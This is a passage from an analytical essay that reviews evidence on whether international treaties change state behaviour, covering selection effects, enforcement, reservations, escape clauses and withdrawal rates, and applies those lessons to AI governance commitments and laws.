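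Braumoeller and colleagues conclude that both sides were right. They estimate that accepting Article VIII would have required about 10.5 points more change, on average, from the countries that did not accept it than from those that did, which suggests that the article attracted countries that could comply more easily. Their model also has a weak point, because it assumes that neighbours' policies affect a country's restrictions only by making the country more likely to accept the article. A government might copy its neighbours without promising anything.

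Even so, the most plausible reading is that an optional promise had a small, lasting effect without any formal penalty for breaking it. Simmons's explanation is that a government that broke the promise would damage its reputation with investors.

### Human rights treaties and a review of 224 studies

Evidence on human rights treaties is more discouraging, although the first large study probably made it look too bleak. Oona Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) compared 166 countries over almost 40 years in areas including torture and fair trials. Countries that had ratified a treaty often behaved no better than her model predicted they would have without it, and sometimes worse. Hathaway suggested that ratification lets a government improve its image easily when few people check what it does afterwards.

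Selection can hide a treaty's benefit as well as create the appearance of one. If governments with bad records ratify because others press them to, members will look worse than non-members even when the treaty helps. Changes in measurement can also hide a benefit. Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that human rights monitors had become better at finding abuses and stricter about what they counted, so a country whose conduct stayed the same would appear to get worse. After correcting for this, Fariss found that parties to the Convention against Torture tended to have better records. Counts of AI accidents could mislead in the same way if developers get better at noticing them.

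In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Simmons combined statistics with case studies and found that ratifying human rights treaties improved countries' practices on average. The gains were largest in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. People there have reasons to demand more rights and some chance of getting them, and campaigners and lawyers can cite a ratified treaty. The statistical analysis depends partly on finding factors that affect ratification but don't otherwise affect rights, and few such factors exist.

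Neumayer's *Do International Human Rights Treaties Improve Respect for Human Rights?* found that ratification rarely improved respect for human rights across all countries. Improvement was more likely in more democratic countries and in those whose citizens took part in more international non-governmental organisations. This fits Simmons's account of domestic pressure. The two differ on how much stable democracies gain, perhaps because those countries have less room to improve.

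The widest survey is by Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They searched 24,096 records, found 224 studies that measured treaties' effects, and combined 199 estimates from 82 of them. Trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security showed no measurable effect on average.

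Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that enforcement, including financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies, was the only design choice that appeared to help in those five fields. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency showed no such benefit. The researchers had planned to compare enforcement mechanisms before seeing the results, in a published protocol titled *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*. Estimated effects were also larger when studies measured from the date of signature than from ratification or entry into force.

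The averages have serious limits. To combine results as different as child labour and trade flows, the team converted each one to a Z-statistic, which divides an estimated effect by its margin of uncertainty. A tiny effect measured very precisely can therefore score higher than a large one measured poorly. The selection problem also applies to treaty design. Governments may accept sanctions mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, which would make sanctions look more useful than they are.

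Poirier and Hoffman conclude that, outside trade and finance, future treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the effort. That conclusion is too strong, because an average effect of zero can include some treaties that work and others that backfire. But anyone proposing an AI treaty that relies only on reporting should explain why it would do better than earlier treaties of that kind.

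### Reservations and optional protocols

Some evidence suggests that governments that enter reservations to a treaty may be more committed to it than those that accept the whole text. In *Qualified Ratification*, Neumayer (2007) examined six core human rights treaties and found that liberal democracies attach more reservations, understandings and declarations than other countries do. One explanation is that liberal democracies take their obligations seriously and exclude what they do not expect to perform. A dictatorship can accept everything because nobody at home will hold it to the text.

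Neumayer studied the statements governments wrote when they joined, which do not show how those governments behaved later. The statements also range from clarifications to reservations that remove a clause's main effect.

The content of a treaty also affects how many reservations it attracts. Zvobgo, Sandholtz and Mulesky recorded reservations to each paragraph of ten core human rights treaties. They expected more reservations to paragraphs that imposed strong, precise duties requiring domestic action, and *Social Pressure in the International Human Rights Regime* cites their work as evidence that demanding obligations do attract more. A treaty can therefore have many members and few reservations because its text is vague.

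Governments also use reservations to protect themselves from their own institutions. McKibben and Western argue in *‘Reserved Ratification’* that leaders foresee how people could use a treaty to challenge their policies and enter reservations to prevent it. Other research, summarised in *Social Pressure in the International Human Rights Regime*, suggests that reservations weaken a treaty's effect by keeping domestic standards low and undercutting judges who would otherwise apply international ones.

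These findings are compatible, because a government that expects its courts to enforce a treaty has the most reason to remove the parts it dislikes. Its reservation is evidence both that it takes the remaining duties seriously and that it has avoided some duties that would have changed its conduct.

Optional protocols raise a similar difficulty, because a state can do what a protocol requires without joining it. *Death Penalty Abolition and the Ratification of the Second Optional Protocol* (Neumayer, 2008) compares countries that abolished the death penalty with those that also joined a UN protocol against it. Western European governments pressed Eastern European members of the Council of Europe to abolish the death penalty. Membership made abolition more likely but had no influence on whether a country ratified the protocol. Richer countries were more likely to ratify, although wealth made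 no difference to abolition.

A list of the protocol's parties would therefore miss countries that had changed their law under pressure. The study explains which countries abolished the death penalty and which ratified the protocol, but it does not test whether joining the protocol stops a later government from bringing executions back, which is the main benefit a binding promise could add.

### Escape clauses and deeper promises

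An escape clause lets a party suspend a duty temporarily without leaving the treaty. It could weaken a treaty, but it could also persuade cautious governments to promise more. Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, tested this on world trade rules, which let a country charge extra duties on imports sold at unfairly low prices. A government needs suitable domestic procedures to use this option, so they compared countries with and without those procedures.

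Kucik and Reinhardt found that countries able to use the escape clause were more likely to join the World Trade Organization, accepted tighter limits on their tariffs and charged lower tariffs in practice. Governments may set up the procedures for using the clause because they already plan to open their markets, so the researchers modelled the two decisions together. That helps, but the result still depends on the model separating them correctly.

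According to *Over-commitment and backsliding in international trade* (2016), deeper trade commitments make backtracking more likely. Trading partners have less trust in countries with a weak rule of law, so they demand larger concessions from them, and these countries can end up promising more than they can deliver. Demanding more from less trusted parties may therefore lead to ambitious agreements with poor compliance.

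World trade rules set conditions for using an escape clause, and other members can challenge a country that misuses it. OpenAI judges for itself whether it may relax a safeguard because of a rival. The trade evidence therefore gives more support to a clause that an outsider can review than to one that a company controls.

### How often states leave treaties

Withdrawal from multilateral treaties is rare but not extraordinary. In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt counted 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 multilateral treaties from 1945 to 2010, and 572 exits in which one state left while others remained, or about one exit for every 130 ratifications. A wider count found 1,547 withdrawals from 1945 to 2004. It is probably higher because it includes exits that several states coordinated, which Schmidt leaves out.

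Neither total gives the yearly risk that a member will leave. A state that ratified in 1950 had 60 years to leave before Schmidt's data end, while one that ratified in 2009 had one year. The totals also mix minor technical agreements with major arms treaties. As the Geneva Conventions show, a low exit rate is weak evidence of compliance.

Schmidt cites research finding that one exit makes others more likely, and therefore studied the effects of 222 initial exits, to avoid counting states that were following another. In the seven years after such an exit, the remaining members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with the state that had left. States outside the treaty did not react similarly. The decline extended to agreements on other subjects only when a state left a security or economic treaty.

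Schmidt compared members with non-members before and after each exit, which rules out many other explanations but not all of them, because relations between a treaty's members may already have been getting worse for another reason. The 7.9% is also an average, and losing a few future agreements may not deter a government that thinks a treaty threatens its security.

Some governments leave and return within a few years, as the Soviet Union did with the World Health Organization and Indonesia did with the United Nations, which it left in 1965. Easy exit encourages cautious states to join and perhaps to promise more, but it gives other states less reason to invest in an arrangement that a member could soon abandon.

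Changes of government also make commitments less stable. Grieco, Gelpi and Warren (2009), in *When Preferences and Commitments Collide*, found that shifts between left and right in a country's leadership affect whether it complies with commitments on open capital markets. A treaty that one party's president negotiates can therefore be most at risk after the other party wins an election, as the Paris climate agreement was in the United States.

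### Applying the evidence to AI

The selection problem already affects AI commitments. Anthropic published its safety framework eight months before the Seoul commitments, in which companies pledged to write one. The pledge therefore cannot have caused Anthropic's framework, but anyone who simply counted signatories' frameworks would attribute it to the pledge. A fair test would record what each company did for several years before and after it signed, as von Stein did for IMF members.

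It is too early to learn much from withdrawals. If all 21 signatories of the Council of Europe's AI convention ratified it and left at Schmidt's rate of one exit per 130 ratifications, we would expect about 0.16 exits over several decades, so several years without one would be almost no evidence that the convention was unusually stable. A treaty that restricted frontier AI would give states much stronger reasons to leave than most treaties in the data did.

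Exit statistics are even less useful for companies, because a company can drop a commitment without withdrawing from any pledge, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Researchers would need to compare successive versions of each company's policy and record which duties became stricter, looser or conditional.

The findings on enforcement support laws with penalties, such as the EU's AI Act, over pledges that rely on disclosure, but only indirectly, because a regulator that fines a company has much more power over it than most treaty bodies have over a state. Disclosure may also be more useful in AI than in human rights, because developers can learn from each other's accidents.

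Researchers must also separate the effect of a safety practice from the effect of promising to adopt it. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* makes this distinction for smoking, noting that many of the policies the tobacco treaty recommends work, but that this does not show that the treaty led governments to adopt them sooner. Outside audits could likewise make AI models safer even if the White House Accord did not influence which companies hired auditors.

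New laws may eventually allow better comparisons. For example, researchers could compare companies just above the $500 million revenue threshold in California's SB 53 with companies just below it, which should be similar in most other ways. The law currently covers too few companies for this to work, and companies near the threshold may copy the leaders or prepare to cross it.
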